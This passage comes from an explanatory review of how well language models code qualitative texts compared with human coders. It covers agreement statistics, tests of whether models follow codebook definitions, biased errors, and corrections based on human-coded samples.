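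The evidence for equal quality is therefore strongest on the tasks where the students agreed well. The codebooks still helped the models on the other tasks, since random labels would have an average α near zero. The models also agreed with the students slightly more than the students agreed with each other. The models may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have chosen the most common reading of a contested text more often.

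The students are also easier to match than a trained team, as the paper acknowledges. The difference between trained and untrained coders was large for the credit-claiming codebook, so a model that matches untrained coders could still be far behind a trained team.

The results therefore support using a strong model in place of a careful but untrained person with the same instructions, but not in place of a trained specialist. For texts that remain ambiguous even under a clear codebook, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range of results instead of choosing one label.

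### Models that apply codes too often

Models did worse in a study where coders had to find relevant passages as well as classify them. *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues, 2026) used ten codes for how articles portrayed nurses, such as exhaustion, public support and resignations. Two researchers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro coded the same 31 articles. Krippendorff's α was 0.703 between the two researchers, 0.487 between the main researcher and GPT-5, and 0.507 between the main researcher and Gemini.

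Both models applied codes about a third more often than the main researcher did.

| Code | Main researcher | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses are exhausted | 16 | 38 | 27 |
| Better internal conditions | 11 | 28 | 29 |
| The other eight codes together | 111 | 115 | 127 |
| Total | 138 | 181 | 183 |

The paper suggests that models code any sentence in which a concept appears, while people code only passages where it matters to the story. GPT-5 may instead have read just two of the code definitions too broadly. Those two codes account for 39 of its 43 extra uses, and it applied the other eight almost exactly as often as the researcher did. Both models, for instance, coded a sentence about a hospital struggling to process paperwork as describing exhausted nurses.

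Some of the disagreement may come from how coders divide the text rather than how they interpret it. If a researcher marks three sentences about tired nurses as one passage and a model marks each sentence separately, the model has used the code three times and the researcher once. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may explain much of the low α.

The human benchmark was also hard to match. The two researchers had built the codebook together while coding all 317 articles in the collection, including these 31, whereas the models had only the codebook, which each had first rewritten for its own use. A third person with only the codebook might have done no better than the models, but the study did not include one.

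#### A focus group of medical students

*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) shows how a low rate of false alarms can produce many extra codes. It used GPT-4o, now outdated, to code a discussion among four students about software that simulates patients. The model made a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the 2,352 combinations of 48 excerpts and 49 possible codes.

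| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 94 | 28 | 122 |
| People: no | 57 | 2,173 | 2,230 |
| Total | 151 | 2,201 | 2,352 |

The model matched the human coders' agreed labels on 96% of decisions, and its average κ across the codes was 0.71. It applied a code in only 2.6% of the cases where the human coders had not. But there were 2,230 such cases, so these additions made up 38% of all the codes it applied.

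GPT-4o often treated a suggestion as something that had happened. When a student proposed adding checkboxes for a patient's history, the model applied a code for putting clinical information together, which the student had not done. It also applied the code "excitement" to several long excerpts in which students described features they wanted. When the researchers reread these excerpts, they agreed that many did sound excited, so some of the extra codes were ones the human coders had missed.

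The study cannot show how close GPT-4o came to a human coder. Two people applied the final codebook and then discussed and resolved their differences, but the paper does not compare the model's performance with how well they agreed before that discussion.

#### Setting a threshold

One remedy is to ask the model how strongly each code applies and let the researcher choose the cut-off. Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, tested this with Muse, a coding tool developed at the research organisation RAND. The model rated each code's relevance to each passage from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1's average κ with human labels was 0.52 with one cut-off for all codes and 0.59 with a separate cut-off for each code.

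The best shared cut-off for most models was 8 or 9, so people usually applied a code only where the model gave it a high rating. The gain from separate cut-offs is probably overstated, because the researchers chose them using the same labels they used to measure agreement. A team should set the cut-offs on development texts and check them on held-out ones.

### Needs in a refugee camp

Models did much better when they had to choose exactly one category for each text. Marston and colleagues tested 46 model configurations on 150 invented accounts of life in a refugee camp. Each coder chose the speaker's main unmet need from nine options, including food, physical safety, "other" and an unrelated response. The codebook explained how to choose between competing needs, and the models and the people received the same wording.

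Two experienced coders reached an α of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements to produce the final labels. Of the 46 model configurations, 32 reached an α of at least 0.80 against those labels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922.

The difference between 0.938 and 0.922 makes Gemini look closer to the human coders than it was. The two coders disagreed on eight of the 150 accounts (5.3%). If the lead researcher settled each disagreement by choosing one of their two answers, a coder matched the final label on about 97% of accounts on average, compared with 92.6% for Gemini. This comparison favours the coders, because the final labels came from their answers. Comparing Gemini with each coder's original labels would avoid both problems.

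Most of Gemini's mistakes were mild. In 6.6% of cases, it chose a need that the speaker had described as important but not the main one, and it chose something absent from the account in only 0.9%. Some weaker models relied on single words, for example by coding accounts that mentioned children as about education.

Of the 14 best configurations, one for each underlying model that reached 0.80, six were weak at recognising discrimination in the accounts. When a clinic turned someone away because of their identity, the correct code under the codebook was "inclusivity", but these models tended to choose medical treatment. None of the 14 was consistently good at using "other" for needs outside the list. The two human coders also disagreed mainly about "inclusivity" and "other", so these categories were hard for both people and models. Physical safety caused disproportionate errors for 13 of the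 14 models but was not a main source of human disagreement, which points to a weakness in the models.

These results may not carry over to real interviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the accounts from outlines that specified a main need, so the intended answer may be clearer than in ordinary speech. The study came from KoboToolbox, which offers AI-assisted coding and so has an interest in the results.

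### Details in research papers

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, compared a model's labels with both individual and adjudicated human labels. They coded 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers on language technology, using 26 questions about how the papers described their human annotators, including their pay, training and recruitment.

| Comparison | Identical answers | Average α |
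|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 79.2% | 0.585 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with adjudicated labels | 79.9% | 0.606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with individual people | 74.8% | 0.602 |

Gemini's answers matched an individual person's 4.4 percentage points less often than a second person's did, yet its average α was slightly higher (0.602 compared with 0.585). The average gives all questions equal weight, even those with very few positive answers. The human α for the annotators' nation of origin was negative because so few answers were positive. With 26 questions, a change of 0.5 in the α of one question shifts the average by about 0.02, which is more than the difference between Gemini and the human coders. The data therefore do not show that Gemini was more reliable than a person, and the percentages of identical answers suggest that it was slightly less reliable.

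Human coders agreed most on what papers stated outright, such as pay, with α above 0.8. They agreed less when they had to infer the answer from a vague description, as with annotators' expertise. The other five models reached an average α of 0.42 to 0.50 against the adjudicated labels. Three of these had downloadable weights and read selected sections or shortened papers, so their lower scores may partly reflect missing text.

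### The behaviour of AI agents

Researchers who study AI systems now rely on model coders too, because agents produce far more text than people can read. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps AI agents took while solving scientific problems, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction and updating a belief. The model then marked which steps drew on earlier ones. In 68% of the records, an agent gathered evidence but didn't use it.

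Two experts also annotated records by hand, and their work supported the study's conclusion that an agent's performance depends mainly on the underlying model. That check does not show how often people would agree with Claude's labels for individual steps. Even if a model coder is nearly always right, its errors can accumulate when a finding combines many labels. Suppose each record has ten pieces of evidence and the agent uses all of them, but the coder misses the link between a piece of evidence and later steps 5% of the time. If one unused piece is enough to count a record as containing ignored evidence, about 40% of records would be counted wrongly (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). This example does not show that the 68% is wrong, but it is a reason for researchers to also check the conclusion about each whole record against human judgement.

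Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ran some of the agents whose steps it labelled. A model could be more lenient or more perceptive about reasoning like its own, so having a model from another developer label the same steps would be a useful check.

### When the gap is small

The studies that report agreement between people give very different answers about how close models come.

| Study | Human–human | Model–human | Human labels used for the model |
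|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, higher-agreement tasks | α 0.61 | α 0.47 to 0.64 | Individual, untrained |
| Nakamura and colleagues, lower-agreement tasks | α 0.28 | α 0.29 to 0.44 | Individual, untrained |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, 22 topics | κ 0.62 | κ 0.64 and 0.80 | Individual |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | α 0.585 | α 0.602 | Individual, after group practice |
| Marston and colleagues | α 0.938 | α up to 0.922 | Adjudicated |
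| van den Berkmortel and colleagues | α 0.703 | α 0.487 and 0.507 | Main researcher, who helped write the codebook |

A model can come close to human coders without coding well, because the human coders may agree little with each other. In the political science study, the models came closest to the human level, or exceeded it, on the tasks where people agreed least. In the machine-translation study, two of the models also tended to exceed human agreement where it was especially low.

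Clear categories raise agreement for people as well as models. The Cold War codebook is the best evidence, because the texts and coders stayed the same while the rules changed. Muse gives weaker support. A combination of three models reached an average κ of 0.61 on all the codes tested and 0.71 on the 11 with clear definitions. Matveyenko and colleagues call 0.71 human-level reliability but do not compare it with agreement between people on those codes.

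Even clearly defined codes can require inference. Among the 11 clearly defined codes, κ ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 for the subjects of scientific abstracts but was only 0.46 for hate speech and 0.55 for trauma. Models also had trouble with needs that refugees implied rather than stated. Inference makes coding harder for people too, so it widens the gap between models and human coders only when people understand an implication that the model misses, as may have happened with physical safety.

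Rare codes make any gap between models and human coders hard to measure. Four of the political science tasks had positive labels on fewer than 14% of texts, and human α was below 0.45 on all four even though pairs of students agreed more than 85% of the time. In the medical focus group, people applied each code to an average of 2.5 excerpts. A researcher needs more positive examples than that to conclude that a model codes better or worse than a person.

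Model strength matters most among weaker models. In the refugee study, Mistral Large 3 had an α of only 0.169, while the intervals for most pairs of the 32 best configurations overlapped. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised α from 0.651 to 0.838 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.733 to 0.868 for Gemma 4 31B, but only from 0.815 to 0.853 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. A team choosing among strong models will therefore probably gain more by improving its codebook than by switching models.

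Training people together can widen the gap between human coders and a model, but only if they learn rules that the model never receives. The Dutch researchers had coded hundreds of articles together, and the models fell well short of them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' annotators also practised and discussed cases together, but the team put detailed rules for each question into the model's instructions, and Gemini came close to the human level. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies differ in many other ways. A team could test the explanation directly by giving its final codebook to a new person and a model, then comparing both with the trained coders on the same texts.

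## What high agreement does not establish

A model's labels can't necessarily replace people's just because it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, though this is a common argument for model coding. The 14-study comparison supports the claim that models agree this often, at least with careful people who have only a written codebook. But whether the labels can replace people's also depends on which definitions the model applies, whether its mistakes lean in one direction, and how the researcher chose the model, and agreement is weak evidence about all three.

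### Whether the model follows the definitions

Suppose the tax codebook's definition and the everyday meaning of "tax" give the same answer on 94 of 100 passages. A model that ignored the definition and used the everyday meaning could still match a perfect human coder on those 94. Its six errors would be on passages about things like tariffs and passport fees, which the researcher wrote the detailed rules to handle.

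The problem is worse when a concept has competing definitions. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), also by Halterman and Keith, compares four codebooks' definitions of "protest", which range from about 40 words to more than 700. A model that always used its own idea of a protest might agree well with one project's labels and poorly with another's.

Researchers can test for this by changing the codebook and checking whether the labels change as they should. Halterman and Keith propose seven such tests, including these four.

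| Change | What a coder who follows the codebook does |
|---|---|
| Reverse or shuffle the order of the categories | Gives the same labels as before |
| Replace category names with neutral codes | Gives the code attached to the matching definition |
| Swap the names among the definitions | Gives the name now attached to the matching definition |
| Add an arbitrary exclusion | Rejects the category only if the text contains the excluded feature |

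The last test added a note that a category does not apply to documents about elephants, and added a sentence supporting elephants to some of the documents. Two small models, both now outdated, did poorly on this test. They also did worse when the category names were neutral or swapped. One of them labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the definition of that category excludes education.

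*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He et al.) reports similar tests on four small models that sorted news events into 15 categories. Average F1 was 0.46 when the models had only the category names and 0.63 when they also had definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. Reversing the order of the entries in this fuller codebook changed 21% of the labels, but accuracy only moved from 0.619 to 0.625 because the new labels were right about as often as the old ones. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. Swapping the category names reduced F1 to 0.08.

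When label names are swapped between definitions, a model may score low because it is confused or because it still uses the names' original meanings. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by counting how often the model's labels match the new pairing of names and definitions and how often they match the original one.

| Data set | Mistral-7B: new pairing | Mistral-7B: original pairing | Llama-3.3-70B: new pairing | Llama-3.3-70B: original pairing |
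|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 11% | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 25% | 45% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

Both models applied the original meaning more often than the new definition. The Llama figures come from only 200 documents and one rearrangement per data set, while the Mistral figures average ten rearrangements of 1,000 documents.

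Fine-tuning two small models on human labels raised their F1 under the normal codebook on all three data sets, but it did not solve the problem. On the Pakistan reports, it raised the share of Mistral's labels that matched the original pairing of labels and definitions by 29 percentage points, while the share that followed the new definitions did not change. A team that revises a definition but still uses a model trained on old labels may therefore keep measuring the old concept.

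Examples in the prompt can have the same effect. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new name but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 was about 0.02, scored against the new pairing of names and definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. Researchers who change a definition should therefore check the label on every example.

These tests are harder than ordinary coding. A person told to write "march" for every rally would also make mistakes, and He and colleagues did not give people the same task. Their swapped prompts kept some of the original names, which gave the models conflicting instructions. The models in all these tests are small or outdated, so stronger ones may do better. Adding the definitions raised F1, so they did have some effect.

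A more natural test is to measure agreement separately on passages where the codebook departs from everyday usage, such as those about tariffs and passport fees.

#### The wrong definition with similar accuracy

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied how nine now-outdated models coded toxic language. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the answer was to each data set's definition. Within a data set, models whose answers were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41).

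Adding a definition and examples to the instructions corrected 35% of the labels that a model had gotten wrong without them. Among errors that the model had made with more than 90% stated confidence, adding them corrected 21%.

The researchers also supplied definitions from other data sets, some narrow, such as hate speech against particular groups, and others broad, such as any disruptive behaviour in a game.

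| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Texts labelled positive, compared with the reference | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data set's own | 82.0% | Reference | 88% |
| Hate speech, from a study of news comments | 82.6% | 7 points too few | 91% |
| Hate speech, from a study of Twitter | 78.5% | 12 points too few | 88% |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4% | 13 points too many | 89% |

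One of the wrong definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the right one, and the models' stated confidence did not indicate when the definition was wrong. The models did respond to the definitions, labelling fewer texts as toxic when the definition was narrow. Accuracy differed by only two points between the Twitter and gaming definitions, but the share of texts labelled toxic differed by 25 points, so a study of how common toxic language is would reach very different conclusions depending on which definition it used.

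### Errors that lean in one direction

Suppose human coders find mentions of inheritance tax in 10 of 100 passages, and a model finds those 10 plus 5 more. They agree on 95 passages. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, so κ is (0.95 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.77. But the model's estimate of the share of passages that mention inheritance tax is 15%, which is 1.5 times the human figure.

A second model misses 2 of the 10 mentions and wrongly adds 3. It also agrees with people on 95 passages, but its κ is slightly lower, at 0.73. Most of its errors cancel out, so its estimate of the share, 11%, is much closer. Choosing the model with the higher κ would therefore give a worse estimate.

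Most studies compare groups, so it also matters which group the errors fall in. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passages from each of two parties, and human coders find a mention in 10% of the passages from each. The model finds all 200 mentions and wrongly adds 100. Its overall κ with the human coders is 0.77 however those 100 errors are split between the parties.

| Labels | Party A | Party B | Difference |
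|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Model, errors divided equally | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Model, all errors in Party A | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The last row could arise if Party A's speakers often complain about probate fees and the model counts these complaints as inheritance tax. A regression of the model's labels on party would then give a coefficient of 0.10, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.13. The difference would come entirely from the model's errors, even though the interval excludes zero.

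When the label is the outcome in a linear regression, regressing each passage's error (the model's label minus the human label) on the same variables gives the bias in each coefficient. In this example, the average error is 0.10 in Party A and 0 in Party B, so the bias is 0.10. Calculating agreement separately for each party would also reveal the problem, since κ is 0.62 for Party A and 1 for Party B.

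Errors that occur at the same rates for both parties' passages can still make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 20% of Party A's passages and 10% of Party B's mention inheritance tax. A model that finds 80% of real mentions and wrongly marks 5% of the other passages would mark 20% of Party A's passages and 12.5% of Party B's, reducing the difference from 10 points to 7.5.

People's errors can also favour one party. But two coders can have the same κ with Anna and different biases, so a researcher who wants to replace a person with a model should compare the model's errors with the person's in each group that the study will compare.

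#### How often model labels changed the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often labelling errors change the result of a study. The title uses "hacking" in the statistical sense, as in "p-hacking". They collected 37 coding tasks and used 18 models, now outdated, to label the texts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels.

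When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and one in the opposite direction 4% of the time. The overall error rate, with the two cases weighted equally, was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models.

High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. In one case, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between human–human agreement on a task and this risk. Human agreement had little room to vary, though, because they had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, leaving many tasks with an α of exactly 1.

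The 31% overstates the extra risk from replacing a person with a model, because the study treated the human labels as correct and a second person's labels would also have changed some conclusions. Many changes occurred near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, where a few different labels can turn a significant result into a non-significant one. But some clear differences also disappeared or reversed.

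### Choosing among models and prompts

Many combinations of model and prompt usually reach acceptable agreement with human coders. A researcher who chooses among them based on the study's results can often get the answer they want. Baumann and colleagues tested about 90 to 125 combinations per hypothesis. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it for 98% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false difference for 70% of hypotheses and missed a real one for 68%.

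A researcher can tune a prompt toward an expected result without cheating. Someone who expects Party A to talk more about taxes than Party B may see no difference, blame the prompt, and revise it until the difference appears. Each revision may seem reasonable, and the final prompt may produce labels that agree well with human labels.

Choosing a model by its agreement with people, before running the main analysis, removes much of the freedom to pick a model for the results it gives. But a small sample often can't show which of the leading models agrees best with people, and those models can still lead to different conclusions. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) ran the same regressions with labels from several models, including GPT-5.5. Across three data sets, the choice of labels could change a coefficient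 from positive to negative.

The models' errors help explain why. In one data set, on incivility in politicians' tweets, a small version of GPT-5.5 missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and mislabelled 16% of the civil ones. Gemma 4 found more of the uncivil tweets but mislabelled more of the civil ones. For 46% of all the tweets, at least one of six models gave the wrong label, far more than the error rate of any single good model would suggest.

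Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model, prompt and settings before the analysis, and reporting every combination tried. A researcher can also repeat the main analysis with every model that passed the agreement test. The conclusion depends on the model if the estimates differ widely, and is more secure if they are similar, although the models can share errors.

### Correcting estimates with a human-coded sample

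Researchers can remove the bias from model labels without making the model more accurate. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), uses a random sample of human-coded texts to estimate the model's errors and adjust the results.

1. The model codes every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample, and people code those texts without seeing the model's labels.
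3. Each text in the sample gets an adjusted label: the model's label, plus the human label minus the model's label, divided by the probability of being sampled.
4. The other texts keep the model's label.
5. The researcher runs the analysis on the adjusted labels.

In the example with all the errors in Party A, suppose people code 200 of each party's 1,000 passages, so the sampling probability is 0.2. The model wrongly marked 100 of Party A's passages, and about 20 of these are in the sample. Each of the 20 gets an adjusted label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4. A label of −4 makes no sense for a single passage, but it cancels the errors in four passages that nobody checked. The 20 adjusted labels add up to −80, the 80 unchecked labels add up to 80, and the total is zero.

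The table shows what each method would estimate if the sample had exactly the same error rates as the whole collection.

| Labels | Estimated difference between parties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels for all 2,000 passages | 10 points | 6.9 to 13.1 |
| Human labels for 400 passages | 0 points | −5.9 to 5.9 |
| Model labels corrected with the 400 human labels | 0 points | −4.6 to 4.6 |
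| Human labels for all 2,000 passages | 0 points | −2.6 to 2.6 |

The uncorrected model labels give a narrow interval around the wrong answer. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 670 human-coded passages, so using the model avoids coding roughly 270 passages by hand. High agreement is still valuable because a more accurate model would narrow the corrected interval and reduce hand coding further.

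Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same basic idea. It calculates an estimate from the model's labels, then adjusts that estimate by the average error in a human-coded sample. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a related method that sends human coders more of the texts the model seems likely to get wrong, then uses each text's known chance of selection to avoid bias. In the study's tests on politeness, stance and political leaning, confidence intervals based only on model labels often failed to contain the true value.

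#### What the corrections assume

Every text must have a nonzero probability of being sampled, and the researcher must know that probability. Passages that already happened to have human labels do not qualify, nor does a sample of only the texts on which models disagreed. The sample should also exclude texts used to revise the prompt. The model may make unusually few errors on those texts because of overfitting, which would make the correction too small.

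The original method is for studies where the label is the outcome of a regression and all the texts are available at the start. It doesn't automatically cover speeches added next year, when politicians may talk about taxes in new ways and the model may make different errors.

These corrections also treat the human labels as correct. If Anna finds taxes in 10% of passages and Ben finds them in 14%, correcting with Anna's labels moves the estimate towards 10%, and correcting with Ben's moves it towards 14%. The confidence interval does not account for this difference. Tai and Li warn that statistical correction cannot remove the bias from an incomplete concept. If the codebook wrongly leaves out social security contributions, the human coders will leave them out too, and so will the corrected estimate.

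In Baumann and colleagues' tests, correction reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. However, 100 texts are too few to detect most real differences.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask why researchers need models at all if they always have to code a human sample and end up with wide intervals. They propose combining several models. In their tests, a combination of models with downloadable weights recovered much of the precision lost in the correction. The gain depends on the models' accuracy, so a team can first code a small random sample to estimate whether the models would save enough human work.

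### Texts with more than one defensible label

Correction requires a true label for every text, but a text about a congestion charge may not have one if the codebook can be read two ways. Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which give a range instead of a single answer. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper bound counts them all as a yes.

Suppose 100 of Party A's 1,000 passages clearly mention a tax and another 50 are ambiguous. Between 10% and 15% of its passages then mention a tax. Party B has 100 clear mentions and 20 ambiguous passages, also out of 1,000, so its share is between 10% and 12%. The difference could be anywhere from 2 points in Party B's favour to 5 points in Party A's, so we cannot tell which party mentions taxes more often. If Party A had 200 clear mentions instead, it would lead by 8 to 15 points, however the ambiguous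 passages were coded.

Reading every text to decide whether it is ambiguous would take as long as coding the whole collection. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use disagreement among several models as a first guess. A researcher then judges a random sample of texts and uses the results to adjust the guess, with the same formula that corrects model labels:

adjusted ambiguity = guess + (judgement − guess) / probability of being sampled

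This adjustment applies only to the sampled texts, and the other texts keep their guessed values. The researcher calculates both bounds from the adjusted values. The adjustment matters because models can agree on a text that people read in two ways, or disagree on one with a clear answer.

The basic version of the method assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct, though Nakamura and colleagues also offer a version that relaxes this assumption. It also relies on the researcher to recognise when a text has a second defensible reading. Marking too few texts as ambiguous can make the range too narrow, while marking too many only widens it, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever the researcher cannot rule out a second reading.

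The bounds are most useful when few texts are ambiguous. Pairs of students agreed on 98.7% of texts when coding negative campaigning, so the three students were split on about 2%. For emotive rhetoric, pairs agreed on 53.3%, so the three were split on 70%. If every split text counted as ambiguous, the range for the share of texts containing negative campaigning would be about 2 points wide, and the range for emotive rhetoric would be 70 points wide. A 70-point range would be almost useless for measurement, but it would show that the codebook needs work before anyone uses the labels.

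Reporting a single estimate instead of a range often means adopting a rule such as coding every unclear case as a no. Such a rule can raise agreement, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that it can also make the labels less valid.

### When reliability is the wrong goal

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement as a standard, for people as well as for models, because they see coding as a way of developing an interpretation. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, treat the researcher's perspective as a resource rather than a source of error. On this view, two researchers who code an interview differently may both have learned something from it.

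Suppose a man who lost his job when a factory closed tells an interviewer, "We managed." One researcher hears pride in the family's resourcefulness, and another hears resignation. If they have to agree, they may settle on a code such as "coping", which is easy for anyone to apply but leaves out what each of them noticed. Over a whole project, such compromises could favour obvious features of the text over subtle ones. A model that applied "coping" as consistently as two people would have reproduced their compromise, which is less interesting than what either of them first heard.

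How much agreement matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is that one man's words express both pride and resignation, readers can judge the evidence for themselves from the interview and the argument built on it, and a κ would add little. But to claim that men expressed resignation more often than women, the researcher needs the codes to mean the same thing in every interview. Otherwise the difference could come from who coded which interviews, or from a change in the researcher's interpretation halfway through.

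Researchers can require reliability without believing that each text has one meaning. Nakamura and colleagues quote Krippendorff's view that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities. Krippendorff still requires agreement because other people need to be able to apply the same rules and produce the same data, even if different rules would be equally reasonable.

The objection to requiring agreement is strongest while researchers are still deciding what to look for, because the requirement can end a useful disagreement too early. A model's fluent explanation could do the same. Once researchers begin to count, the case for requiring agreement is at its strongest. If a team reads 30 interviews closely to develop its codes and then has a model apply them to 3,000 more, it needs evidence that the model codes those 3,000 reliably.
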